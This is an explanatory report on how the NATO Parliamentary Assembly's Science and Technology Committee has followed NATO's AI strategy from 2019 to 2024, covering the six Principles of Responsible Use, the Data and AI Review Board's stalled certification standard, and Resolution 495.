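# The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's Science and Technology Committee on NATO's AI Strategy

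## The committee, its 2019 report and the strategy of October 2021

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America. In October 2021 it adopted its first strategy on artificial intelligence (AI), which included six Principles of Responsible Use for AI in defence, and it revised the strategy in July 2024. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly, a separate body of legislators from the same 32 countries, has followed military AI mainly through its Science and Technology Committee. The committee adopted a report on the subject in 2019, and the Assembly took a position on NATO's strategy in Resolution 495 of November 2024.

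NATO and the NATO Parliamentary Assembly are easy to confuse by name, and both have a Secretary General. NATO also runs a Science and Technology Organization, a research body separate from the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee. When legislators in the Assembly call for something, they do not commit NATO to it, which is easy to forget when reading the two organisations' documents side by side.

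### What the Assembly is and how it makes a text

Parliamentarians created the Assembly in 1955 on their own initiative. The North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding agreement, makes no provision for it, as Francken told the Belgian parliament on behalf of its delegation (*Assemblée parlementaire de l'OTAN*, 2024). Member countries' parliaments and governments fund the Assembly directly, and its 2025 budget was about €4.9 million. NATO describes the Assembly as independent and as a link between the alliance and national parliaments.

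The NATO Parliamentary Assembly now has 281 delegates from member countries, according to its *Assembly Structure*. Each parliament chooses its delegates to reflect its own balance of parties. Under the Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* (2021), members of a government, including defence ministers, cannot be delegates. The United States sends 36 delegates and Slovenia three. Most of its work happens in five committees. In 2021 the Science and Technology Committee had 49 seats, of which seven were American and nine belonged to small delegations that cannot vote in every committee.

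The committee elects a legislator, called the Rapporteur, to write a report on a subject, and the Assembly's staff in Brussels do much of the research. The Rapporteur presents a draft in spring, hears colleagues' comments, and revises the draft for the annual session in autumn. The Rapporteur largely decides how far to follow the comments. The committee then debates the report, votes on amendments, and decides by a simple majority of the votes cast whether to adopt the report, take note of it or reject it. The Assembly warns readers that, until that vote, the document represents only the Rapporteur's views.

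Reports go no further than the committee. For a resolution, the Rapporteur writes a draft, the committee amends and approves it, and the full Assembly then votes on it in plenary, again by simple majority. Resolutions mostly address the governments and parliaments of the member countries. Requests to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, take a separate form, the recommendation, and the rules mention an expected reply only for recommendations.

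None of these texts is binding. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly says this of its "policy recommendations", a term that includes resolutions, and adds that NATO's Secretary General responds to each in writing. Resolutions therefore receive a reply too, although the rules might suggest otherwise. NATO traces the practice to changes that followed a Council decision of December 1967. In February 2018 David Hobbs, then the Assembly's own Secretary General, called it "unthinkable" that NATO would not respond formally, according to openparliament.ca (2018). The Canadian legislator Leona Alleslev, later a Rapporteur of the committee, said the same day that NATO had no real obligation to respond or to act on what the Assembly sent it (openparliament.ca, 2018). Both statements can be true, because NATO can reply by custom without being obliged to.

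The replies to the Assembly's six resolutions of 2019, which NATO (2020) issued together, give some idea of how fully NATO answers the Assembly's requests. Resolution 454 urged governments to consider a structure inside NATO to monitor the democratic credentials of member states. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's Secretary General, in effect declined, replying that the United Nations, the Council of Europe and similar organisations were well placed for that kind of work. Resolution 459, on cyber defence, came from the Science and Technology Committee. Among other things, it urged Allies (NATO's member states) to adopt a NATO cyberspace doctrine by the end of 2019. Stoltenberg welcomed the resolution and listed at length what NATO was already doing, but did not mention the doctrine. A written reply therefore shows that NATO has considered the text, but it need not address every request.

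### The Tonin report of 2019

Matej Tonin, a Slovenian legislator, wrote the committee's report on AI, which the committee adopted in London on 13 October 2019. *Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Tonin, 2019) starts from the view, common among defence experts, that AI could affect every sphere and degree of warfare. It looks closely at software that helps people make sense of a situation and choose what to do (information and decision support) and at machines that can carry out tasks with little or no human control (robotic autonomous systems). It then discusses technical and non-technical challenges, including the debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems (roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention). It also covers some strategic implications and surveys military AI efforts in Europe and North America.

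Tonin drew two main conclusions. The first was that the Allies leading in defence innovation must keep their lead by investing in research and development on AI for defence. The second was that the gap in AI between Allies must stay small enough to be bridged by interoperability, the ability of Allies' forces and systems to work together.

These two demands conflict. If the leading countries spend more, the gap between them and the rest grows, unless the rest also spend more or the leaders share what they build. The gap was already visible in 2019. According to *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation*, France's armed forces ministry presented its own military AI strategy that April, two and a half years before NATO released its first.

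In 2019, before NATO had an AI strategy, the committee's two main conclusions were requests concerning money and cohesion. Neither dealt with rules for responsible use. The report includes the debate on autonomous weapons among the challenges, but not in its main conclusions.

The report also had no formal route to a reply from NATO. None of the Assembly's six resolutions that year was about AI, so the plenary did not vote on Tonin's conclusions and Stoltenberg had no AI text to answer. The committee continued to press for investment. In September 2020 Alleslev, by then its Special Rapporteur, presented a draft report on defence innovation to 38 parliamentarians online. She warned that NATO's technological edge was "rapidly eroding", partly for lack of funding (NATO Parliamentary Assembly, *NATO Parliamentarians Highlight Need to Speed Up Defence Innovation*, 2020).

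### The strategy and its four aims

NATO released its first AI strategy on 22 October 2021. In the published text, NATO sets itself and the Allies four aims:

1. to lead by example in developing and using AI responsibly for defence and security
2. to speed up the adoption of AI in military capabilities and improve interoperability
3. to protect and monitor their AI technologies and their ability to innovate, which includes putting the Principles of Responsible Use into practice
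4. to identify and guard against malicious use of AI by states and other actors

The second aim is close to Tonin's worry about the gap between Allies. This is weak evidence that the committee influenced the strategy, because the published text does not mention the Assembly and NATO had already been concerned with interoperability for decades. The text offers much less on Tonin's other conclusion. Allies commit to cooperating to maintain NATO's technological edge, but not to spending any particular amount.

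NATO says it will carry out "appropriate" risk or impact assessments before it deploys AI. National test centres under a planned innovation programme, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), could support this work, and NATO's AI test centres are to develop best practices for Allies. Allies should also draw up security certification requirements, with audits that stress-test systems against attackers.

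### The six principles, applied to one tool

The principles themselves run to a sentence or two each, and they are abstract enough that an example helps. Suppose the army of one Ally builds a tool that scans drone photographs and draws a box around anything it classes as a military vehicle, with a confidence score next to the box. An analyst accepts or rejects each box. Accepted boxes go into a report, and a commander may later choose targets from that report. (The tool is invented, and so are all the numbers about it below.)

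**Lawfulness.** Allies are to develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law where these apply. This adds no new rule for the tool, because humanitarian law already requires the commander to distinguish military targets from civilian objects. The commander still has that duty when the tool puts a box on the screen. The army's lawyers would have to work out whether the commander can still meet it when software has pre-sorted the evidence. If the army used the same tool on roads in its own country, the lawyers would also have to check other laws, such as those on privacy.

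The principle of **responsibility and accountability** requires people to apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and requires clear human responsibility. If the tool marks a school bus as a missile launcher, the analyst accepts the label and a strike follows, investigators must be able to identify which person is responsible. That might be the analyst, the commander or the officer who fielded the tool with too few analysts to check its output. The principle sets no minimum time for checking each label, so an analyst given four seconds per photograph would still formally count as responsible.

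**Explainability and traceability.** Under this principle, AI should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with procedures for reviewing it at NATO or national level. To reconstruct how the school bus got into the report, the army would need records of the photographs that trained the tool, the version in use that day, the boxes it drew and what the analyst did with them. The analyst would also need to know whether a score of 0.8 means that eight in ten such boxes really contain a military vehicle, or whether scores are only useful for ranking boxes. Allies do not promise that anyone can fully explain why the tool drew a particular box, which would be hard to do with modern image recognition.

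**Reliability** is the principle that gives testers the most guidance. Each application must have explicit, well-defined use cases, and Allies must test its safety, security and robustness within those use cases for as long as it is in service. The army might define a use case as "armoured vehicles, open country, daylight, summer" and find that the tool detects 95 of 100 vehicles under those conditions. If it detects only 60 of 100 in snow, winter is outside the use case, and the army must either keep the tool out of winter operations or define and test a new use. A software update also requires new tests. The principle doesn't set a pass mark, so someone else must decide whether 95 is good enough and how many false alarms are tolerable.

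**Governability** requires Allies to use AI for its intended functions, allow for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and be able to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off when it does not behave as intended. Detecting a problem is harder than switching the system off. If an update makes the tool start drawing boxes around tractors, the unit can deactivate it only if someone notices by comparing the tool's boxes with the analysts' rejections over time. The unit also needs enough people who can still read the photographs unaided, or it will not be able to manage without the tool.

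**Bias mitigation.** Allies must take proactive steps to minimise "any unintended bias" in developing and using AI and in the data behind it. Elsewhere in the text, NATO explains this in terms of individual traits such as gender and ethnicity, which are more relevant to sorting job applications than to finding tanks. But the principle also covers the vehicle tool, which could easily be biased. If most of its training photographs came from one region, it may mistake another region's ordinary lorries for military ones, putting the civilians who drive them at risk. The army would have to look for such differences before deployment and correct the data where it found them.

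The words "autonomous" and "weapon" do not appear in the published text. The six principles apply to all types of AI applications, including autonomous weapons, but they neither ban such weapons nor require a person to approve each attack. "Appropriate human-machine interaction" can describe the analyst with the photographs, and an Ally could argue that it also describes a weapon that its operators only supervise. Leaving this open was probably deliberate, because NATO decides by consensus and all 30 countries that were then members had to accept the wording, whereas the Assembly can pass a resolution over the objections of a minority. The strategy therefore did little to settle the debate that Tonin had listed among the challenges in 2019.

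### What the principles commit Allies to

In the strategy, NATO and the Allies commit to ensuring that every AI application they build or might deploy follows the six principles throughout its life. This commitment is political, and it explicitly leaves existing national and international obligations unchanged. An Ally therefore cannot use the principles to relax a treaty duty or a stricter national rule, and the legal duties of the army with the vehicle tool stay the same.

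NATO calls the principles a baseline, so any Ally may ask more of itself, and notes that some Allies already had national principles. The minimum is unclear, however, because "appropriate" or "appropriately" qualifies the central demand in three of the six principles, and each Ally can read the word in its own way. One army might require two analysts to confirm every box while another settles for spot checks, and both could say in good faith that they comply. This is a weakness in a text that is supposed to enable interoperability, because if the first army receives a target report from the second, it cannot tell from the principles alone how much checking was done.

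Legislators face a further difficulty because NATO published only a summary of the strategy in October 2021. The summary sets no deadlines for putting the principles into practice, does not require Allies to report how they apply them, and names no office to judge whether an Ally has complied. The full document may contain some of these provisions, but legislators without access to it cannot check, or hold ministers to any commitments it contains.

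A member of parliament could still ask the defence ministry whether the vehicle tool has a written use case, who tested it and in what conditions, who answers for its errors and who may switch it off. Missing documents would be strong evidence that the ministry is not following the principles. If the ministry produces them, the legislator learns that a test took place but not whether the result was good enough, because the public text sets no standard for judging it. Legislators can also question only their own government. A Slovenian member can press the minister in Ljubljana about Slovenian software, but Slovenian troops may one day act on boxes drawn by another country's tool. Delegates to the Assembly can compare the answers they get at home and urge governments to disclose more, but they cannot compel disclosure.

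Someone had to define "appropriate" in terms a tester could apply before anyone could check compliance. In October 2022, NATO set up a Data and AI Review Board to turn the principles into practical tools.

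## From principles to a certification standard, 2021 to 2023

### The Review Board

NATO's defence ministers agreed to create the Data and AI Review Board on 13 October 2022, a year after they had endorsed the strategy. According to NATO's announcement, the board was to govern the responsible development and use of AI and data across the "NATO Enterprise", which means NATO's own headquarters, commands and agencies. The six principles apply much more widely, because they also cover AI that the Allies build or might deploy. Most of the alliance's forces belong to the Allies, so most of its military AI probably will too. The board does not directly govern a national army's use of a vehicle-spotting tool, as in the earlier example.

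Each member country nominates one person to the board. NATO (2022) allows nominees from government, universities, companies and civil society, and lists philosophy, the social sciences, computer science and law among the useful fields. By February 2023 the board also included some of NATO's own experts and representatives from Finland and Sweden, which were still waiting to join the alliance. NATO's summary does not provide for the Assembly to take part in the board or see its work.

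The board has three tasks. It writes toolkits that turn the principles into steps a project team can follow. It guides NATO's own bodies in applying the principles. It also shares what it learns from this work with Allies, and each Ally decides whether to use it.

Inside NATO, the main check is a self-assessment. If a NATO agency owned the vehicle tool, the project's owner would periodically assess how well the project follows the six principles, reviewing whether the use case has changed, who is responsible for errors and whether anyone has tested the latest version. Such a project is plausible, since NATO was already piloting AI for imagery analysis in early 2023. The owner knows the project better than any outsider, and the assessment should at least produce a written record. But owners also have reasons to judge their own projects favorably, and NATO's summary lists no one to check their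 answers and no consequence for a bad one.

Nothing in the summary gives the Review Board the power to examine a system and stop it, though its name suggests that power. NATO calls it a forum and a focal point, and instructs it not to raise "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". This is partly sensible, because project teams would look for ways around a slow board. But NATO gives no rule for deciding which barriers are necessary, so anyone who dislikes a requirement can call it unnecessary.

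That October the ministers also endorsed an Autonomy Implementation Plan, which covered a subject the published strategy had left out. In its summary of the plan, NATO confirms that the six principles apply to autonomous systems that use AI, and gives the Review Board a role in applying them to those systems. On lethal autonomous weapons, NATO aligns itself with the 2019 guiding principles endorsed by the parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, under which international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems. The summary does not require a person to approve each attack, so the board had to work out what "appropriate" human involvement means without a NATO rule on that question.

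### A standard for process

The Review Board first met on 7 February 2023 and began its first task, a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO (2023) expected to complete it by the end of that year, an ambitious schedule for a board with nominees from some thirty countries. The standard would also cover data projects and turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", particularly for governability, traceability and reliability.

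The idea of certification predates 2023. The reliability principle, which the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) reproduces, called for testing through "established NATO and/or national certification procedures". Armed forces have long had such procedures for aircraft and munitions, but these do not specify what an examiner should look for in a set of training photographs.

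*NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026), a study based partly on interviews with senior officials, presents NATO's principles of responsible use as, in part, an attempt to persuade private firms that the alliance is ethical and trustworthy. NATO had struggled for credibility with these firms in the past. A certificate might help, because it would give a start-up with doubts about military work firmer assurance than a list of values.

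NATO describes the planned standard as a "process standard", meaning one that checks how people developed a system rather than how well the finished system performs. NATO has not published the standard's steps, so the following is only what one would expect it to contain.

For the vehicle tool, an examiner using a process standard would go through the project's records to find out whether the army defined the use case before it began testing, whether it knows where the training photographs came from, and whether anyone checked if most of them show the same region. The examiner would also look for who approved the test results and who must repeat the tests after a software update. If the records are in order, the project passes, and the examiner never has to run the tool. A product tester could ignore the records and give the tool 1,000 photographs with known contents, count the vehicles it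 missed and the school buses it marked as missile launchers, and compare the totals with a pass mark.

The two methods can give opposite results. A careful team may document every step and record that its tool finds only 60 of 100 vehicles, while a careless team with better photographs or better luck may build a tool that finds 95. The first team could pass the process standard and fail the product test, and the second could do the reverse.

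A process standard had practical advantages for NATO. Besides imagery analysis, NATO was piloting AI in cyber defence and in work on climate change, and no single pass mark would make sense for all of these. Test results also go out of date when developers update the software, but a rule that they must retest after each update remains valid. However, a process standard cannot settle how well a tool must perform. It could oblige the army to choose a pass mark and name the officer who approved it, but 95 would still be the army's own choice. Another Ally's army that received target reports from the tool would learn from the certificate that someone had tested it properly, but would still have to ask for the results.

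### Who would certify whom

NATO's summary does not name a certifying body. Project owners carry out their own assessments, and once NATO has issued the standard, "stakeholders" within its bodies are to ensure compliance. It is unclear whether an independent examiner would review any project. Without one, certification would amount to a declaration by the people who built or bought the system.

Compliance would be mandatory for NATO's own bodies and voluntary for Allies. It is less clear whether companies would have to comply. NATO announced in February 2023 that the standard would help "industries and institutions across the Alliance", but mentioned no obligation. A company would probably have to comply only if NATO or an Ally required it in a contract. Because NATO's own bodies own only a small part of the alliance's military AI, the standard would not be binding for most of it.

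Allies might still adopt the standard out of self-interest. Matthew K. Johnson, then the Pentagon's director for responsible AI, gave one reason at a conference in autumn 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*. If two countries have aligned their certification processes and one certifies a model, the other may not have to certify it again. That would save a good deal of time when forces need to connect their systems for a joint operation. But this only works if the processes match, and a standard that each Ally can adopt in part or not at all does not guarantee that.

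### Whether NATO finished the standard

No public record shows that the Review Board completed the certification standard, by the end of 2023 or since. The best evidence is the timeline on NATO's *Innovation and technology* page, which NATO updated on 30 November 2026. It lists the start of the work in February 2023 but not its completion. The timeline also lists the opening of a regional office in London a month later, so NATO would probably have added a finished standard if it wanted the public to know about it.

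Older documents fit this picture, although none is strong evidence alone. In *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, Nguyen (2024), a NATO adviser on data and AI, listed NATO's milestones on new technologies up to May 2024. The list includes the creation of the Review Board but no standard. However, most of the other entries are strategies and plans, so a technical standard might not have qualified. Nguyen also wrote that one of the main challenges was that technology was outpacing the development of rules and standards. In its revised strategy of July 2024, NATO still treated a baseline for certifying AI as future work.

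Johnson said that the Pentagon had worked with NATO to develop a version of its own Responsible AI Toolkit and had matched it to NATO's principles. The American original is an interactive checklist that anyone can read online. Tradewind AI, a Pentagon procurement site, presents it as a self-evaluation resource for teams at any stage of a project. NATO's version was not public when Johnson spoke.

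NATO may therefore also have finished the certification standard and kept it internal. An internal standard could still guide NATO's agencies, but it could do little to win public trust or help companies prepare, which were among the reasons NATO gave for writing one. More likely, the work stalled or became part of NATO's broader efforts on testing, though no published document confirms what happened.

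As of late 2026, NATO still calls the Review Board the focal point of its efforts to govern responsible AI. A legislator who asks a defence ministry whether a tool meets NATO's certification standard has no public text to check the answer against.

### What the committee wrote in 2022 and 2023

The Science and Technology Committee had the opportunity to take this up when it adopted reports in November 2022, a month after ministers created the Review Board, and in October 2023, less than three months before the standard was due. Three of these reports dealt with subjects close to military AI.

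None of the committee's reports from 2021 to 2023 was about AI as such. In the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's list of the committee's reports from 2017 to 2025, the term appears only in titles from 2019 and 2024. The subjects in between included hypersonic weapons, bioterrorism, undersea infrastructure and 3D printing.

The first Rapporteur for the report on the resilience of science and technology was Nusrat Ghani, from Britain. *Strengthening Alliance S&T Resilience* (Ghani, 2022), the preliminary draft of 9 May 2022, dealt mainly with Chinese and Russian espionage, supplies of rare earths and NATO's ability to innovate. It covered NATO's recent initiatives in some detail, including the Innovation Fund and the accelerator DIANA, and devoted a section to disputes over norms and standards. Yet it did not mention the AI strategy that NATO had adopted seven months earlier, the strategy's six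 principles or any certification of AI.

This omission is surprising because Ghani was worried about the problem that the principles address. The draft warns that international rulemaking is slow while innovation is fast, and that AI for national security will significantly affect international law. It recommends that Allies strengthen their "common understanding of ethical standards" for new technologies, both as a basis for international legal frameworks and to improve interoperability. NATO's principles were supposed to do much of this, and Ghani could have asked whether they were working or what they lacked.

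The draft takes no position on human control, though Ghani mentions debates about human-machine interaction and Russia's possible use of partly autonomous drones in Ukraine. Ghani also expected AI to require a "tremendous effort" to teach personnel of all ranks what its use implies. Without such training, the analyst who accepts or rejects the vehicle tool's boxes could be formally responsible for them but not understand how the tool fails.

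Most of the other recommendations concerned capacity. Ghani wanted more investment in cybersecurity, maritime and satellite technology, more staff with technical skills, less dependence on foreign suppliers and closer work with the European Union. The draft also describes bureaucracy as an obstacle to adopting technology and calls for greater tolerance of risk in public investment. A certification standard adds bureaucracy, so the committee might have had reservations about it.

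Sven Clement of Luxembourg took over as Rapporteur and presented the final report later in 2022. Its short abstract in the Assembly's list stresses research, development and NATO's technological edge, much as Ghani had, and does not mention the AI strategy. NATO set up the Review Board between the draft and the final report, so Clement's text may not have the same omissions as Ghani's.

The same year, the Icelandic legislator Njall Trausti Fridbertsson wrote *Technological Innovation for Future Warfare* (Fridbertsson, 2022). According to its abstract, the report covers new technologies, early observations on the war in Ukraine and, briefly, how NATO was adapting. The abstract does not mention the AI strategy, the principles, certification or human control, and it contains no recommendations. Fridbertsson presented a draft that May, arguing that NATO countries and their partners needed technology,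 fresh thinking about how to fight and closer interoperability to keep their lead over adversaries, according to an Assembly press release that I-AML reposted. The Assembly did not include the AI strategy among the main points in the abstract, but the abstract is short, and the full report may well discuss the strategy in its overview of NATO's adaptation.

The third report, *Developing Future Capabilities* (Weingarten, 2023), came closest to addressing human control. In it, Joe Weingarten, a German legislator, examined robotics and autonomous systems for the committee in October 2023. He considered swarming, in which many drones operate together, one of the greatest challenges of the future battlefield. According to the abstract, very few fully autonomous systems existed, if any, but technical progress would make them possible, and nobody knew what swarms of AI-controlled drones would lead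 to. Weingarten raised the risks of autonomous systems at the end of the report. The abstract does not show whether he wanted a person to approve each attack, what he recommended, or whether he discussed NATO's principles, which by then explicitly applied to such systems.

In its review of the year, the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Bolstering NATO’s Technological Edge & Economic Resilience* quotes Weingarten on the importance of drones in Ukraine and the "profound impact" autonomous systems will have. It also reports that NATO's Deputy Secretary General, Mircea Geoana, spoke to the Assembly in Copenhagen that October about leading the development of norms for new technologies. The standard meant to put NATO's own norms into practice was then due within three months.

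The war in Ukraine probably explains some of the committee's priorities. Russia's full-scale invasion began four months after NATO released its AI strategy, and Fridbertsson called the invasion's effect on security "a seismic shift". Drones and supply chains were more urgent than a certification procedure. The committee returned to AI as a subject in its own right in 2024, with Clement as Rapporteur.

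## The revised strategy and Resolution 495, 2024

NATO released a revised AI strategy at its Washington summit on 10 July 2024, while Clement was still revising his report. It again published only a summary. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) pointed out the same day that the summary contained few details but made generative AI a top priority. The Assembly took a position on the revised strategy that November in Resolution 495.

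### What NATO changed

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or sound on request. The best-known example, OpenAI's ChatGPT, appeared in November 2022, thirteen months after NATO released its first strategy. In the revised strategy, NATO calls it vital to use such technologies "as soon as possible" where they apply. It also distinguishes narrow AI, which performs a specific task, from foundation models, which can perform many. The vehicle tool in the earlier example is narrow AI, while a chatbot that a staff officer uses to summarise patrol reports, translate intercepted messages and draft orders runs on a foundation model.

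NATO kept all six Principles of Responsible Use, but they are harder to apply to the chatbot than to the vehicle tool. The reliability principle requires explicit, well-defined use cases, and much of the chatbot's appeal is that it has no fixed use. A tester can give the vehicle tool 1,000 photographs and count its mistakes, but forty patrol reports have no single correct summary. The army could probably satisfy the principle by treating each of the chatbot's three jobs as a separate application and testing them one at a time. The army would still need to stop the officer from giving the chatbot a fourth, untested job, and NATO's summary contains no guidance on how to do that.

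NATO seems aware that the principles leave some questions open. It lists accountability in teams of people and machines among the issues that "merit NATO's attention". The list also includes a possible shortage of good public training data, AI's energy consumption, and the difficulties of using civilian products in a military setting.

The revised strategy also covers disinformation in much more detail. In 2021 NATO had the general aim of guarding against malicious use of AI. Now it warns that AI-enabled information operations might affect elections, divide the alliance and demobilise societies and armed forces during a conflict. The remedies are much less detailed. NATO proposes foresight work such as scenario planning, but the summary contains no plan for detecting or answering a fake video during an election campaign.

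Legislators had their own reasons to worry about disinformation. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Annual Presidential Report 2024* (2024) describes a historically high number of consequential elections that year in member and partner countries. The Science and Technology Committee had discussed disinformation in March during a visit to the Czech Republic that included the headquarters of Czech military intelligence, according to Pouzyreff's *Rapport d'information sur l'activité de la délégation française* (2025).

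NATO became more concrete about adoption. It wants Allies to take "measurable steps" to integrate AI into their forces through commitments in the NATO Defence Planning Process, in which Allies agree on capability targets for each country. Its language on responsible use is less specific, referring to a "growing range" of standards, assessment templates, review processes and other tools. NATO could therefore check fairly easily whether an Ally has brought AI into its air defence, but the summary contains no similar measure of whether the Ally follows the principles when it does so.

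### Shared testing and a baseline

The most useful change for anyone applying the principles concerns testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it works for its intended use. The vehicle tool could pass verification by finding 95 of 100 vehicles, as the army specified, but fail validation because it draws so many false boxes that tired analysts accept them without looking.

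NATO wants to have the main elements of an alliance-wide system for such checks in place, built on the test centres affiliated with DIANA. Allies and NATO should have access to specialised laboratories and to sandboxes, closed environments where a failure does no harm. These facilities should be able to determine whether an application is safe and consistent with the six principles under varied technical, procedural and operational conditions. The procedural conditions matter because the tool's errors become dangerous only if the analyst relies on them, so a good test would include analysts.

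Shared test facilities would help small Allies most. An army that cannot afford to assemble 100 armoured vehicles in deep snow could test its AI tool at a centre that has them. Shared facilities would also help Allies trust each other's tools, because an army that receives target reports from another country's tool could ask for test results from a laboratory it already knows.

NATO is vaguer about certification. It plans a "baseline recommendation of best practices" in TEVV and certification, but the public summary gives no date for it. This is more modest than the Review Board's earlier plan for a full standard, and the summary does not mention the Board. NATO also writes that it must first learn more about which testers, safety bodies and certifiers exist and how mature they are.

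### Clement's report

Clement titled his special report for the committee *NATO and Artificial Intelligence: Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities*. He probably presented a draft at the Assembly's spring session in Sofia in May 2024, following the committee's usual timetable. Pouzyreff reports that French delegates raised ethical questions about AI and biotechnology at that session.

Clement's central claim, as the NATO Parliamentary Assembly summarises it, is that the incorporation of AI into Allied armed forces is an irreversible trend. He concludes that NATO, as a democratic alliance, should "strike a balance between political and military considerations", so that the use of AI is ethical, legal and responsible while Allies still gain the military benefits. Clement put responsible use at the centre of the committee's argument in 2024, whereas Tonin's two main conclusions in 2019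 had concerned investment and the gap between Allies.

The argument depends largely on the claim that the trend is irreversible. If it is true, a general refusal to use military AI is pointless and legislators should concentrate on the conditions of its use. The claim seems right about the trend as a whole, but it does not make any particular system inevitable. An army can still reject a vehicle tool that misses too much or reserve it for exercises.

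The resolution, which Clement also presented to the committee, shows more clearly than the Assembly's summary what he and his colleagues wanted governments to do. The summary does not include his assessment of either of NATO's strategies.

### What the Assembly adopted in Montréal

The committee discussed the draft resolution on 24 November 2024, according to the Staten-Generaal's *Verslag van de Jaarvergadering 2024 te Montréal* (2025), the Dutch parliament's account of the session. The plenary adopted it the next day as Resolution 495. Drafts can change considerably in committee. In Montréal, the Defence and Security Committee accepted 14 of 18 amendments to its own resolution on missile defence, according to a German Bundestag report. Several drafts on AI circulate under the Science and Technology Committee's name, but the Assembly's position is the adopted text, which appears in its compilation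 of policy recommendations for 2024.

The resolution welcomes NATO's revised strategy and reaffirms the six principles. The Assembly also raises two problems that NATO's summary does not discuss: armed forces are adopting AI at a pace that strains civilian oversight, and most AI regulation leaves out defence.

The European Union's AI Act excludes military use, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) notes, and no unified international framework fills the gap. In its summary, NATO asks that responsible adoption reflect the UN General Assembly's "landmark resolution on AI", but this is presumably the resolution of March 2024, which applies only to AI outside the military domain. Armies therefore have few rules written specifically for military AI besides NATO's principles and whatever their own governments have issued.

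The Assembly makes ten requests, lettered a to j, to the governments and parliaments of member countries. On implementation, it wants governments to promote AI for civilian and military purposes, so that the alliance keeps its technological edge, while dealing with the operational, ethical and legal difficulties. It also asks for risk assessments and for guidelines that people apply "on the ground". For the vehicle tool, such a guideline could go well beyond the principles by setting a minimum time for checking each box and requiring a second analyst whenever a box lies near a school.

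Request b deals with common standards. The Assembly urges Allies to continue "developing and enforcing joint operational and tactical standards", and names three obstacles to working together:

- Misaligned data: one army labels a vehicle "armoured carrier" and another labels the same vehicle "light tank", so a tool trained on both sets of photographs learns a muddle.
- Data sovereignty: a country's laws may forbid it to send drone photographs abroad, even to an Ally that needs them to retrain its tool.
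- Gaps in system integration: the tool may work perfectly but produce reports that another army's command software cannot open.

(The examples are illustrations and do not come from the resolution.) The word "enforcing" is stronger than anything in NATO's summary.

The Assembly wants military, civilian and regulatory representatives to share responsibility for overseeing the ethics of military AI. It also wants governments to balance military and political priorities when they regulate AI, a recurring theme in Clement's report.

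Public trust is another theme of the requests. Governments have practical reasons to seek it, because armed forces depend on civilian software companies, whose staff may refuse military work, and on voters, who pay for the systems. Governments could start building it by publishing more than summaries of the strategy.

### The two texts on certification and oversight

The two texts agree on the principles and differ on most of what would follow from them.

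| Subject | NATO's revised strategy (public summary) | Resolution 495 |
|---|---|---|
| Six principles | Kept | Reaffirmed |
| Testing | Shared facilities and good practice in TEVV | Risk assessments, with no mention of TEVV |
| Certification | A baseline recommendation, with no date | No mention |
| Oversight | "Review processes", with no named reviewer | Military, civilian and regulatory representatives |
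| National parliaments | No mention | Addressees of the requests, but with no new power |
| Autonomous weapons | No mention | A convention |
| Nuclear weapons | No mention | Human control over their use |

The Assembly's silence on certification is hard to explain, because the Review Board's standard was almost eleven months overdue when the Assembly voted. Legislators who wanted to know whether the principles were working could have asked for the standard by name. The committee may have thought that its request for joint standards covered certification, but armies can meet joint operational standards without certifying their tools. For example, two armies could label their photographs identically, exchange them without legal trouble and still both rely on a tool that nobody had tested properly.

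Risk assessments come closer to testing but cannot replace it. An assessment might record that the vehicle tool could mistake a school bus for a missile launcher, with severe consequences. Finding out whether this happens once in 50 photographs or once in 50,000 requires running the tool on pictures of buses. NATO's revised strategy is vague about testing but still more practical on the subject than Resolution 495.

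The Assembly is more specific than NATO about oversight. Under NATO's self-assessment for its own projects, the owner of the vehicle tool judges the tool. Involving a civilian official and a regulator would add reviewers whose careers do not depend on fielding it. But in many countries no regulator has authority over military AI because, as the Assembly notes, most regulation leaves out defence. Governments would have to extend a regulator's mandate or invite one in as an adviser, whom the army could ignore.

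Parliaments could provide a stronger check, but the resolution proposes no new power for them, such as a right to regular reports from defence ministries. In Montréal, Jacqueline O'Neill, Canada's ambassador for women, peace and security, urged delegates to press their governments to report to national parliaments on that agenda, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Report of the Parliamentary Delegation to Canada and the 70th Annual Session* (2025). A similar request on AI would have taken little effort and given legislators a regular occasion to ask who tested a system and what the results were. Any parliament can still demand such reports, but the resolution gives a reluctant ministry no extra reason to supply them.

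### Weapons and international norms

The Assembly departs furthest from NATO in its call for a convention on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2022 Allies confirmed that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons, but a convention would create new obligations for the countries that joined it. The European Parliament wants a prohibition, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. A convention could instead ban some autonomous weapons and set conditions for the rest, for example by requiring that an operator be able to call off an attack.

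Either version would be difficult to obtain. The European Parliamentary Research Service says the United States promotes flexible standards that favour innovation, and it blames geopolitical tensions and conflicting strategic interests for the lack of consensus on global rules. American delegates are too few to block a resolution in the Assembly on their own, but a convention without the United States would not cover the alliance's largest armed forces.

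Human control over the use of nuclear weapons is less contentious. US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the same idea at a meeting in Lima nine days before the Assembly voted. But even with human control, it is hard to ensure that people have reliable information when they decide. A president with six minutes to respond to an AI-generated warning of incoming missiles has little chance to check it.

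Governments also discuss military AI at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a non-binding Blueprint for Action, and Spain hosted the third in February 2026. At the first summit, the Dutch foreign ministry launched a commission of experts, GC REAIM. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the commission's guidance, covers the risks, opportunities and governance of military AI. The commission held its last meeting during NATO's 2025 summit in The Hague.

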